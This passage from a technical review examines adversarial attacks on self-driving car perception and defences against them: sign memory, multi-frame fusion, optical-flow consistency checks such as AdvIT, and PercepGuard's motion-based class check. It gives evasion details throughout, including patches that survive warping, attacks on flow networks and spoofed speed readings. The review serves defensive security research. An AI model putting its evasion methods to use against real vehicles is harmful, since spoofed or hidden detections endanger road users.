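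The result still makes the previous section's evidence less reassuring. Most published attacks succeed only in short bursts of frames. A tracker can absorb a burst that merely hides an object, but a burst is enough to hijack a track. *F&F Attack*, a later method against trackers, also combines erasing true boxes with adding false ones around them, because hiding alone takes many successive frames. Hijacking might be harder with physical patches, since the false box has to appear on a chosen side of the car from a moving viewpoint.

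Hijacking also produces implausible motion that a check could detect. In the worked example, a parked car appears to reach 6 metres per second sideways within two frames, an acceleration of about nine times gravity. The tracker accepts this because it tests only for overlap. A limit on acceleration would flag it, unless an adaptive attacker used smaller shifts over more frames. The check would also have to respond to brief events. *Weighted Average Precision* counts an attack as valid only if it outlasts the reserved age, so applying that rule would exclude a three-frame hijack.

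### Cars that remember signs

Three of the four commercial cars in the study by Wang and colleagues store a sign until they have passed it, whereas a typical tracker drops an undetected sign within about three seconds. The group parked each car, placed a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and removed it. When they drove past the spot 20 to 60 seconds later, those three cars still responded to the sign every time.

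Wang's group suggest that this memory may be a major reason why 28 of their 30 hiding tests failed. Their results, set out by car, do not support this very well:

| Car | Signs it reads | Remembers a sign after 60 seconds | Hiding attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 2 of 12 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

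Attacks fooled only one of the four cars, which had the memory, while the only car without it resisted every attack. Four models are too few to show whether the memory protects a car, but a simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that the patterns, which the team had optimised on other detectors, rarely fooled these detectors at all. Against C2, the two successful patterns must have worked almost continuously, since a single clear detection would have put the sign in memory.

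The low test speed made the sign harder to hide than it would be on the road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and about three seconds at 35 mph. By the study's reasoning, each extra second gives the car another chance to detect the sign and store it in memory, so a pattern that failed in the car park might do better at normal speed.

Memory helps appearing attacks, as the same test demonstrates without any adversarial pattern: someone held up a sign for a second, and a minute later the car still acted on it. Wang and colleagues put the probability that a false sign gets into memory at

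SysAA = 1 − product over all distance ranges of (1 − f)^(d/(nvt)),

where f is now the share of frames in which the false sign appears, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in their formula for hiding. They applied both formulas to a pair of patterns from one earlier paper, one for hiding signs and one for creating them. Against a detector that the attacker knew fully, the hiding pattern worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing one. With memory taken into account, the hiding pattern beat the system for 45.1% of signs and the appearing one for 87.6%. Against six detectors that the attacker did not know, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%.

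These results are calculated, and the study did not test appearing attacks on the cars. The calculations treat successive chances as independent, which overstates how much memory hinders hiding attacks and helps appearing attacks, though memory does have both effects. According to the study, a defence added on top of memory can defeat a hiding attack by restoring the sign in a single period long enough for the car to store it, but to defeat an appearing attack it has to suppress the false sign in every such period.

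Misclassification falls somewhere between the two, and its outcome depends on a design choice that Wang's group did not test. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, an attacker needs a pattern that works at the edge of the detector's range. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign determines the outcome, while at a stop sign the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, and that the attack did not require access to the car's software, so it is possible in principle. That result is seven years old and doesn't show how current cars resolve conflicting readings.

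This kind of memory works for signs because they don't move. If a car remembered a pedestrian's position for a minute, it would brake for someone who had already crossed. For moving objects, the main protection is therefore still a tracker with a short reserved age.

### Networks that fuse several frames

Some detectors take several past frames as input and learn how to combine them. This can help them find an object that another vehicle blocks in the current frame. It might also help against attacks, since a network that has earlier, clean frames of a car could give less weight to a corrupted one.

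In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that takes four frames, each half a second apart, and detects the objects in the last one. They trained versions of it on two public sets of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes, and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. They then optimised a single patch, covering about 1% of the image, to work on every scene. The patch cut the score for cars from 73.2 to 6.2 on nuScenes and from 74.8 to 13.6 on KITTI.

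One experiment tested how much of the history an attacker needs by adding noise to only some of the four KITTI frames. Noise on all four cut the score from 74.8 to 2.1, and the most damaging partial attack cut it to 2.7. The weakest attack, noise on only the oldest frame, left the score at 58.5 even when the noise was optimised for that frame alone. The frames just before the current one mattered most. Noise on the current frame alone was significantly weaker, so a clean history gave some protection, but an attacker who reaches the last few frames gains nearly the full effect.

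They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images that the training process generates as it goes. It took five times as long as normal training. The scores for cars on nuScenes were:

| Network | No attack | Patch | Faint noise over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Trained against patches | 74.0 | 61.9 | 27.7 |
| Trained against noise | 72.2 | 3.5 | 71.9 |

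Training protected the network mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Pavlitskaya and colleagues judge training against noise the most effective, but on nuScenes the noise-trained network did slightly worse against a patch than the undefended one. On KITTI, noise training raised the score against patches from 13.6 to 42.8 but lowered the score on clean images by 12 points. Since physical attackers use patches, training against patches looks like the better choice for a car. A training method that needed less computation failed altogether. None of the trained networks withstood noise optimised for one sequence, although a patch made the same way was less effective and left several cars detected. This failure matters less in practice than the others, because a roadside attacker would struggle to tailor a pattern to a sequence the car has not yet recorded.

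Newer detectors combine their inputs into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, and some carry that map forward from frame to frame as a memory. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tried to hide a traffic cone from three of these detectors. BEVFormer uses cameras and a running memory, while BEVFusion and DeepInteraction combine current camera images with current and past lidar sweeps. Cui's group point out that past observations can preserve evidence of an object even when the current view of it is adversarial, which limits an attack designed for one moment. They therefore gave the cone a fixed position in the world and generated how it would have looked to the sensors at each earlier time. For BEVFormer, they optimised the cone's colours through every update of the memory, so that its past appearances also helped to hide it now. This suppressed the cone more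 than an attack that used the same adversarial history but did not optimise through the memory. They had full access to each detector and inserted the cone at 919 placements across 436 recorded nuScenes scenes.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *SABER* to make a detector miss other vehicles. They designed one 3D object whose appearance stays consistent across cameras and frames, and it degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors from various viewpoints and distances.

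In both cases the attacker benefits when the object is adversarial from the moment it comes into view. With fusion, such an object fills the memory with adversarial frames, whereas a patch that begins to work halfway through an approach has to overcome a memory full of clean ones, much as a hiding attack has to outlast the reserved age of an existing track. Fusion may also make an attack that is present from the start harder to notice afterwards, because a detector that averages over time would be expected to flicker less, leaving less variation for a check that uses only its output.

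## Comparing frames with optical flow

Successive frames from a moving car differ almost everywhere because the whole scene shifts and grows in the image. A check that compared them directly would have to tolerate all of that change, so it could miss an attack that changed the image by a similar amount. The check can instead use optical flow to shift the earlier frame to match the later one, and then examine only the differences that motion doesn't explain.

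### Warping one frame onto the next

Optical flow gives each pixel a vector, the number of columns and rows it moves between two frames. Warping shifts every pixel of a frame by its vector to predict the next frame. The example below shows one row of eight pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, as a bright object two pixels wide moves two columns to the right.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
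|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame | 50 | 50 | 200 | 180 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Flow, in columns | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warped frame | 50 | 50 | none | none | 200 | 180 | 50 | 50 |
| Real next frame | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 198 | 183 | 50 | 50 |

Warping reduces the differences between the two frames in columns 5 and 6 from 148 and 133 to 2 and 3. Columns 3 and 4 show wall that the object covered in the earlier frame, so that frame has no pixels for them and the software has to guess their values.

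Real flow vectors are rarely whole numbers. If the object moves 2.5 columns, one of the new pixels falls halfway between the old 200 and 180, and the software gives it the average, 190. This averaging preserves the object but may remove fine noise. If an attacker has added 8 to one pixel and subtracted 8 from its neighbour, the two changes cancel out.

Software estimates flow by matching pixels or by running a neural network, and both approaches assume that an object keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next, as *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains. Some video detectors already use flow to reduce computation by running the full network on occasional key frames and warping its results onto the frames between.

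### Overlapping crops of a single image

The best-known flow check grew out of a method for single images. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied networks that label every pixel of an image as road, car, sign and so on. A pixel's label depends partly on its surroundings, so an adversarial perturbation that works on the whole image may fail on a piece of it. Their check takes two random crops, each 512 pixels across and offset by 32 to 64 pixels, segments them separately, and compares the labels where they overlap. It repeats this for up to 50 pairs and flags the image if the average agreement is lower than on clean images.

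Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the two label maps agree. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both maps assign to that class by the number that at least one map assigns to it, then averages these ratios over the classes. Identical maps score 1.

They attacked two segmentation networks on street scenes from the Cityscapes and BDD100K datasets, using two algorithms, DAG and Houdini, that alter pixels across the whole image. Some attacks replaced the segmentation with a picture of Hello Kitty, and others with a street that had no cars. The check, which uses random crops of the image, detected the attacks with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) close to 100%. Blurring the image also disrupted the attacks, but an adaptive attacker could get round the blur. Random crops were harder to get round because the attacker can't know which ones the check will choose.

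### AdvIT

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, applied the same idea to video, with earlier frames in place of crops. For a current frame X(t) and k earlier frames, the check does the following:

1. It estimates the flow from each earlier frame X(t−i) to the current one.
2. It adds random noise α to the flow vectors and warps the earlier frame with them, which gives a pseudo-frame: warp(flow(X(t−i), X(t)) + α, X(t−i)).
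3. It runs the perception model on the current frame and on each pseudo-frame.
4. It scores how well the outputs agree and treats low agreement as a sign of attack.

The pseudo-frame shows nearly the same scene as the current frame, but its pixels come from an earlier frame. It therefore lacks any perturbation the attacker optimised for the current frame, and any perturbation from the earlier frame has been shifted, averaged and jittered.

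With segmentation, mIoU can score the agreement between two label maps just as it does for crops. Detection needs a measure for boxes. For each box that the detector finds in the pseudo-frame, AdvIT takes the largest overlap with any box in the current frame, whatever the class of either, and averages these values. This definition has consequences that matter for driving. Suppose that a street scene contains ten objects and that, without an attack, each box in the pseudo-frame overlaps its counterpart by 0.9:

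| What the attack does to the current frame | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Hides one sign | 0.81 |
| Adds one false pedestrian | 0.90 |
| Relabels a stop sign, with the box unchanged | 0.90 |
| Removes every box | 0 |

The score counts only boxes in the pseudo-frame, so an extra box in the current frame doesn't lower it. A changed label doesn't either, because the measure ignores classes. The score is sensitive to attacks that disrupt the whole scene, but a hidden sign changes it by only a tenth. Comparing classes and counting unmatched boxes in both frames would make the score reflect changed labels and extra boxes, but it would then also drop whenever a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van.

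Xiao and colleagues tested disruptive attacks, again using Houdini and DAG. They limited the overall size of the perturbation and optimised each frame separately. They tested the check with clean earlier frames and with earlier frames that the attacker had also altered. For segmentation, AUC was 100% in every setting. For detection, the lowest AUC was 97%, in an attack on people that also altered the earlier frames, when the check used one pseudo-frame. With five pseudo-frames, it rose to 100%.

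In one of the segmentation attacks, the false labels moved with the scene. The attacker shifted every class number in each frame's correct label map by a constant, so road might become car throughout the video. Comparing successive label maps would therefore reveal little wrong. AdvIT still reached 100%, presumably because warping destroyed the attacker's noise and the model then labeled the pseudo-frame differently.

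The results get worse as the perturbation grows. These are the AUC figures for three limits on its size, where pixel values run to 255:

| Perturbation limit | Segmentation | Detection, k = 1 | Detection, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 88.3% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 100% | 83.5% | 95.15% |

Xiao's group describe this as a slight decrease that using more earlier frames makes up for. The trend in detection is more worrying for a car, because a printed patch has no such limit and can change a pixel by the full 255. But a patch covers only a small part of the image, so the table's results can't be applied to it directly.

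For the adaptive attack, Xiao's group looked for one perturbation E of the current frame that would give the attacker's target output on the current frame and on all the pseudo-frames. Written out, the attacker minimises

loss(model(X(t) + E), target) + the average over 30 draws of α of Σ loss(model(warp(flow(X(t−i), X(t) + E) + α, X(t−i))), target),

where the sum runs over the k earlier frames. Averaging over 30 draws is the expectation-over-transformation method, applied here to the defender's own noise. The detection rate, which the paper puts above 95% without this attack, stayed almost the same.

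The formula also shows how little this attacker could do. In the second part, E appears only inside the flow estimate. The pixels of the pseudo-frame all come from the earlier frame, so the attacker can move them but can't recolor them, and has to make the model misread a scrambled version of the earlier image. An attacker who sticks a patch on a truck can do more, because the patch is in the earlier frames too.

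### A score for driving video that needs no labels

Engineers also want to measure steadiness when nobody is attacking. The usual measure of a segmentation network compares its output with hand-made labels one frame at a time, so it gives no indication of whether the output flickers, and labelled video is rare and expensive. Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, replaced the labels with the network's own earlier output. If y(t) is the label map for frame t, and ỹ(t) is the previous map after warping to frame t, then

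TC(t) = mIoU(y(t), ỹ(t)),

and the score for a video of N frames is the average of TC(t) over the N − 1 pairs of neighbouring frames.

Varghese's group warp the label map, whereas AdvIT warps the image and runs the model again. The group's method takes less compute because it skips the second run. But it is weaker against an attacker who keeps the false labels moving with the scene, as in the shifted-class attack above, because the two false maps it compares agree.

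They evaluated networks on two sets of street scenes, Cityscapes and CamVid. They suggest using the score online, to flag possibly unstable predictions while the car drives, or offline, for example to find difficult footage to train on. Neither use was designed for security, and the score can't distinguish an attack from ordinary instability. In a follow-up, *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss*, Varghese, Gujamagadi and colleagues (2021) note that segmentation is often unstable between consecutive frames of ordinary video, and they train networks to reduce this. A steadier network should make attacks easier to distinguish from normal errors.

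*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) points out that the score gives every pixel the same weight, although a few pixels of a pedestrian matter more than a large area of sky. It instead looks for motion that doesn't fit inside each pedestrian's bounding box. *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (2021) drops flow and pairs pixels in nearby frames whose learned features are most alike. It reports that this measures the steadiness of segmentation more accurately than flow does. The original score is still in use, for instance in *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026), which uses it to evaluate networks on Cityscapes and BDD video.

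### Where warping fails on the road

Xiao's group found that their check tolerated poor pseudo-frames. As noise in the flow increased, the error of the pseudo-frames rose from 0.045 to 0.16, but the check still detected segmentation attacks with an AUC of 100%. This suggests that poor warps don't lead to missed attacks, at least when the attack rewrites the whole scene. In ordinary driving, the risk is instead that a bad warp makes a clean frame look attacked. The paper's supplement breaks the results down by task, attack and number of frames but not by driving condition, so the discussion below relies mostly on geometry.

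If the camera on the car from the first section has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, then at 25 mph and 20 frames a second, a sign 3 metres to the side of the car's path moves about 2 pixels between frames when it is 30 metres ahead and about 18 pixels when it is 10 metres ahead. At the closer distance, a building 30 metres behind the sign moves only about 4 pixels, so a strip of building about 14 pixels wide comes into view beside the sign in every frame, like the wall in columns 3 and 4 of the example. The warp has no source pixels for that strip, and if it repeats the sign's own pixels there, the pseudo-frame shows a sign with a smeared edge. Smearing is a particular problem at edges because, in Xiao's 2018 tests, segmentation was least certain along object boundaries even on clean images.

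A lower frame rate makes all of this worse. At five frames a second, the sign 10 metres ahead moves 87 pixels between frames and grows from 75 pixels wide to 97. The strip of new background is about 69 pixels wide. Using frames from further back has the same effect. In AdvIT's detection tests, the error of the pseudo-frames rose from 0.069 with one earlier frame to 0.104 with five, so the extra frames that helped against strong attacks were also the least accurate.

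A car that turns through 90 degrees in three seconds rotates 1.5 degrees per frame. This adds about 26 pixels to the flow across the whole image and brings a strip of the same width into view at one side. Parked cars in that strip appear in the current frame but not in the pseudo-frame. They would affect a segmentation score but not AdvIT's box measure.

Glare breaks the assumption of constant brightness. When a low sun hits the lens, or the car leaves a tunnel and the camera adjusts its exposure, the same sign may have a pixel value of 180 in one frame and 240 in the next, and the flow estimate can match it to the wrong pixels. Even if the flow is right, the detector may miss the sign in the glare while the pseudo-frame, built from a clear earlier image, still contains it. The check cannot distinguish this from a hiding attack, and better flow would not help because the disagreement is real.

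### A patch that moves with its object

Man and colleagues object that AdvIT works only against perturbations of limited size. A universal patch, which the attacker has optimised to work on many images, moves with the object it is on. The flow therefore carries the patch's pixels to their correct place in the pseudo-frame, so the model makes the same error on both images and the outputs agree.

The objection seems right in principle, and the details of AdvIT's tests support it. Xiao's group did test altered earlier frames, but with noise optimised for each frame separately, which is the kind most likely to break under warping. A patch trained to survive changes of size, angle and lighting already tolerates much of what a warp does to it. Faint noise may also be less fragile than AdvIT needs. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024), a method for protecting videos from deepfake software, uses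 flow to carry a perturbation from one frame to its neighbours, on the hypothesis that it will stay effective there. If that holds for driving models, an attacker could build a sequence of perturbations that agree with the flow. The same paper warns that flow errors introduce artefacts, which would help the defender.

Man's group made this point in a review of earlier defences. Their experiments compared their own method with two others but not with AdvIT, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Random noise in the warp could still degrade a patch enough to restore the correct output occasionally. Any patch also has to enter the picture at some point, which limits what it can do. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024) relies on that moment and does not use flow. Its defence, ADAV, compares the raw outputs of the YOLOv5s detector on two frames half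 a second apart. Their mean squared difference averaged 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when one of the frames contained a patch that hides objects, and 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) when both were clean. If the values are normally distributed, a threshold of about 37.7 would miss 2.5% of the attacks and flag 2.5% of the clean pairs.

At two comparisons a second, that would be about three false alarms a minute. These are acceptable in ADAV because an alarm only starts a slower step that looks for the patch and masks it. But the check depends on the patch being in only one of the two frames. Half a second after the patch comes into view, it is in both, and nothing in the test described suggests that the difference would stay high.

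### Attacks on the flow estimate itself

A flow check adds a second neural network to the car, and that network can be attacked too. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* summarises earlier experiments by Ranjan and colleagues, who optimised a small patch and pasted it into both frames of a pair. The patch badly distorted the estimated flow, even far from where it was placed. The same patch worked on every vulnerable network they tried, and a printed copy placed in a real scene also worked. Flow methods that don't use neural networks were not vulnerable. Ranjan's group suspected that the vulnerability came from the design that began with FlowNet, the network AdvIT used.

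Ranjan told RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2019* (2019) that some optical flow networks predict motion even when nothing is moving and there is no attack. He said an attack amplifies this fault, and gave the example of a patch on the street that ruins a self-driving car's estimate of motion.

Small changes to the whole image can do the same. *Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Optical Flow Robustness* attacked RAFT, a widely used flow network. The attack moved the flow estimate by about 29 pixels on average when the target was zero flow, and by up to 48 pixels when the target was reversed flow. For comparison, the sign 10 metres ahead in the example above moves 18 pixels.

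It is less obvious whether any of this helps an attacker evade a check. Wrong flow produces a garbled pseudo-frame, and the model's output for it will probably differ from its output for the real frame, which raises an alarm. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants the car to treat its camera as unreliable, and perhaps to stop. To hide a sign without raising an alarm, an attacker must make the model miss it in both the current frame and the pseudo-frame. Ranjan's patch could in principle make the sign unrecognisable in the pseudo-frame by scrambling the flow around it from some distance away, while another pattern hides the sign in the current frame.

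AdvIT's adaptive attack attempted both parts with faint noise and failed. Xiao's group also found that noise optimised against one flow estimator rarely worked on another, so a defender could switch between several. This seems to conflict with Ranjan's finding that one patch worked on all the vulnerable networks. Both results may be right, since a patch with no limit on its brightness is a stronger attack than faint noise, but then AdvIT's result is little evidence about the attacks a car would meet. A conventional flow method avoids the issue if Ranjan's finding about such methods holds for newer attacks.

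Koren et al. (2022), in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, report that simple attacks on optical flow produce output that is fairly easy to recognise as wrong. They added a term that keeps the false flow consistent, which made the attack harder to detect and at least as strong. Their attacks targeted the most important objects in driving scenes.

Some defences make use of the damage that attacks do to optical flow. In *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022), attacks on video classifiers also corrupted the estimated motion, so an earlier frame warped with this flow no longer matched the real next frame. The method adjusts the video until the two match again, which also corrects many of the classifier's errors. It needs no labels and runs while the system is in use. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) also repairs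 videos, first detecting the attack and then applying filters that remove noise within and across frames.

### Cost, and what has replaced flow

AdvIT took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds per check on 2019 hardware, depending on the task. At 20 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds, so the fastest checks keep up with the camera. The slowest fall eight frames behind, during which a car at 25 mph covers about 4.5 metres. Checking against more earlier frames takes longer, since each one needs its own flow estimate and its own run of the perception model. The setting that did best against strong attacks used five earlier frames, which means five extra detector runs for every new frame. A car that already computes flow to save work on its detector would avoid part of the added computation, but the extra detector runs would undo the saving.

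Recent defences for driving tend to learn what consistent video looks like instead of computing it from flow. *AD²* (2026) is a detector for end-to-end driving systems with three cameras whose views overlap. One transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input bear on each other) combines the three views at each moment, and a second compares two successive moments. The system therefore checks for disagreement between cameras as well as over time, so a pattern that fools the centre camera steadily might still be detectable in the left or right view. *AD²* assumes consistency only over short intervals that depend on the camera's sampling rate, so a low frame rate would make it less reliable, as it does flow. It also learns from labelled examples of attacks, and detectors trained this way usually perform worse on attacks unlike those in the training data.

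*PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, checks objects instead of pixels. It combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to catch physical attacks that change its class. AdvIT's box measure does not account for class changes.

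## Checking that an object moves as its class should

The checks in this section compare the class the detector gives an object with how the object moves, so unlike optical flow, they need information about each class. A car that the ego vehicle is following stays near the centre of the image. A pedestrian on the pavement appears near the centre when far away and drifts towards the edge as the ego vehicle gets closer. If the detector reports a person whose box stays in the centre while the ego vehicle drives at 40 mph, the class is probably wrong, even if the detector has reported it in every frame.

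### A classifier that works from boxes alone

PercepGuard, the defence that Man and colleagues tested with a monitor on the back of a truck, learns from recorded driving how each class moves. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items. For each tracked object, it repeats these steps in every frame:

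1. It takes the new bounding box as four numbers: the centre position x and y, the height h and the width w, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. The LSTM combines them with its summary of the track so far.
3. A final layer converts the summary into a probability for each class, for example 78% car and 5% person.
4. Once the track has enough frames, PercepGuard compares the most probable class with the detector's class and raises an alarm if they differ.

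PercepGuard does not take pixels as input, so a sticker, projector or laser can affect it only by changing the bounding boxes. It also adds little computation, since each new frame needs one small update per object.

Man's group trained the LSTM on about 5,000 objects from BDD100K, a set of American driving videos. The objects came from five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. Training used hand-drawn boxes, and testing used boxes from the YOLOv3 detector. The LSTM chose the right class for 95% of the attack-free test objects, which gives a false positive rate of 5% per track. Accuracy stopped improving after four or five frames.

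Some of the errors occur because different scenes can produce similar boxes. When the ego vehicle is turning at a junction, a person standing on the pavement can cross the picture much as a passing car does when the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light, and only the shape of the box separates the two. The patterns also depend on where the video comes from. Pedestrians in American video appear more often on the right of the picture, so Man's group advises against using a network trained on BDD100K in Britain. When they trained the LSTM on video from the driving simulator Carla and tested it on BDD100K, the false positive rate rose to 17% per track.

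The PercepGuard paper also compares its method with SCEME, a defence that checks whether the objects in a single frame belong together. SCEME can't tell a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting car from a leading car falsely labelled "person", since both appear in the middle of the frame. For this comparison, PercepGuard used the Faster R-CNN detector. It detected 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, about the same as with YOLOv3.

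### An attacker who reshapes the box

Man's group gave the adaptive attacker the parameters of both the detector and the LSTM, and had the attacker try to turn a car into a "person". The objective, as the first section described, adds two penalties to the size of the perturbation:

- a misclassification penalty, which is the amount by which the detector's confidence in "person" falls short of its confidence in the best rival class, in the worst frame of the video
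- a stealth penalty, which is the same shortfall in the LSTM's confidence for the whole track

Both penalties have a weight of 100, so fooling the two networks counts for far more than keeping the perturbation small. An attacker who doesn't know about PercepGuard leaves out the stealth penalty. Because the misclassification penalty uses the frame where the attack does worst, the optimisation favours patterns that produce the false class in every frame.

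The results for three sizes of patch, in images 416 pixels wide, were:

| Patch width | TPR, attacker unaware of the check | Objects misclassified, adaptive attacker | TPR, adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacks that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.63% | 73.25% | 98.74% | 0.92% |
| 40 pixels | 100% | 80.49% | 90.33% | 7.78% |
| 60 pixels | 100% | 87.6% | 85.67% | 12.55% |

The unaware attacker changes the label but leaves a wide, car-shaped box, which makes the attack detectable. The adaptive attacker also makes the box tall and narrow. Reshaping a box is easier than moving it, because the patch has to stay on the car. Larger patches make both easier, but a 60-pixel patch would cover the whole rear of most cars in the dataset, and Man's group consider it impractical.

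The LSTM itself does not seem fragile. In a separate test, the boxes were changed directly, without any patch, to find the smallest change that would alter the LSTM's output. For more than 87% of 181 tracks, the altered boxes had to overlap the originals by half or less.

An attacker who can alter more of the scene can change the boxes that much. Man's group simulated a projector strong enough to light everything in view except the sky, an area covering more than half of the pixels. Under this attack, PercepGuard's true positive rate on BDD100K fell to 42.35%.

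The success rates reported for this test don't match the paper's formula, which multiplies the share of objects misclassified by (1 − TPR). For BDD100K the formula gives 88.08% × 57.65%, or 50.8%, but the table has 62.7%. For the matching test on Carla the formula gives 2.8%, but the table has 1.9%. The figures for ordinary patches do fit the formula, so at least one number in each of these two rows is probably wrong. By either BDD100K figure, the attack fooled both networks more than half the time.

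### Adding the car's own speed

A box labelled as a person that stays in the centre of the picture is suspicious only if the ego vehicle is moving. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the leading car's box hardly moves, and neither does the box of a person standing in front of a stationary car. An attacker can therefore pass the leading car off as a person by making its box tall and narrow. To prevent this, Man and colleagues gave the LSTM six more numbers per frame: the ego vehicle's velocity and the object's relative velocity, each in three dimensions. A person can't keep pace with a car at 30 mph, so reshaping the box no longer hides the attack.

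BDD100K as they used it did not supply these measurements, so they generated 1,000 videos in Carla, with three classes: vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. They then let the adaptive attacker, with a 60-pixel patch, falsify the added measurements as well:

| Sensors under the attacker's control | TPR | Attacks that fooled both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.88% | 1.9% |
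| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Lidar measures relative velocity but adds little, because a box grows as the gap closes and so already contains much of that information. The ego vehicle's speed matters more, and an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of the car to falsify it. The TPR is lowest when all three sensors are under attack, which Man's group attribute to the network's greater capacity, arguing that larger models are easier to attack.

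They credit the speed data with raising the TPR from 85.67% to 99.35%. But they measured the lower figure on BDD100K with five classes and the higher one on Carla with three. They report no adaptive test on Carla without the speed data, so the improvement could partly reflect an easier dataset. The speed-sensor row supports their explanation, since the TPR fell back to about 85% once the attacker controlled the speed reading. In the projector test on Carla, where speed data was available, the TPR was 96.91%.

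The speed data did not reduce the false positive rate on Carla, which was about 8% per track with or without it. The paper's abstract reports a 5% false positive rate together with a 99% true positive rate against adaptive attacks. The 5% comes from BDD100K, where the true positive rate against adaptive attacks was that high only for the smallest patch.

### Road tests

In the road tests, Man's group drove behind the truck in a car park by day and night and on a campus street at night. They showed images on the truck's monitor or projected them from the following car's dashboard, and took the speed from the dashboard camera's GPS. They counted an attack as effective if the detector gave the wrong class in three frames in a row. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

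Both misses involved ordinary, unoptimised pictures of people on the monitor. The two vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed, so the LSTM accepted the track as a person's. Man's group argue that a human driver could deal with such cases in time. That may be true of an attentive driver, but a false pedestrian at 2 mph could still keep a driverless car from moving. The TPR for pictures of people on the monitor was 83.3%, which with two misses implies only about 12 effective attacks in that group.

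Every optimised patch that fooled the detector on the road raised an alarm, including the adaptive ones. The adaptive patches were meant to steady and reshape the boxes, but on the road the boxes became less stable. But the monitor could only display a 20-pixel patch, and adaptive patches of that size had almost always failed in the digital tests too. We can therefore learn little from the road tests about the larger patches that sometimes worked.

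Man's group estimate that a 60-pixel patch would need a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000, and that a projector bright enough for daylight costs $375,000 second-hand. A printed panel of the same size would be far cheaper, but it would have to use one pattern for the whole approach, while the digital attacker could optimise a new one for every frame.

### Hidden objects and swapped signs

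PercepGuard cannot detect a hiding attack, because a hidden object leaves no track to check. If the object vanishes partway through an approach, the boxes recorded before then fit its true class, so they raise no alarm either. Man and colleagues acknowledge this limit and, like Wang's group, suggest checking the camera's output against lidar.

The check also gives little evidence of an attack that turns one kind of sign into another, because a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still beside the road and their boxes grow in the same way as the car approaches. The Carla version puts all signs into a single class. Man's group argue that coarse classes are enough for safety because cars, buses and trucks behave alike. This is reasonable for vehicles, but the argument doesn't cover sign swaps, one of the best-known attacks on driving perception. A false stop sign on the back of a moving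 truck is easier to catch because real signs don't move. In the road tests, PercepGuard caught every such false sign that the detector reported.

### How PercepGuard did in another group's test

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, compared PercepGuard with their own defence, which inserts specially designed patches into each image and checks how the detector responds. Following PercepGuard's settings, they built 147 attacked sequences from BDD100K in which YOLOv3 misclassified cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, and the three versions of their defence scored 0.812, 0.831 and 0.834, results they describe as comparable.

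The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

PercepGuard's score of 0.781 is lower than its original results would suggest. If the test had equal numbers of attacked and attack-free sequences, this score corresponds to a TPR of about 67% at a false positive rate of 5%, or to a false positive rate of about 55% at a TPR of 99%. Feng and colleagues don't report the two rates separately for PercepGuard, so it's unclear how much missed attacks and false alarms each lowered the score. The test was small, and they had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a rival method. The result still suggests that PercepGuard's performance depends on how an experimenter builds the sequences.

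### Checking an object's parts

PercepGuard assumes that the attack falsifies the object's class and that the track is roughly right. Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking attack falsifies the track instead, by shifting a car's box until the tracker loses the car. Man's group thought PercepGuard might catch this, because a shifted box tends to move oddly. However, a hijacked car can seem to make an ordinary lane change, which is consistent with its class.

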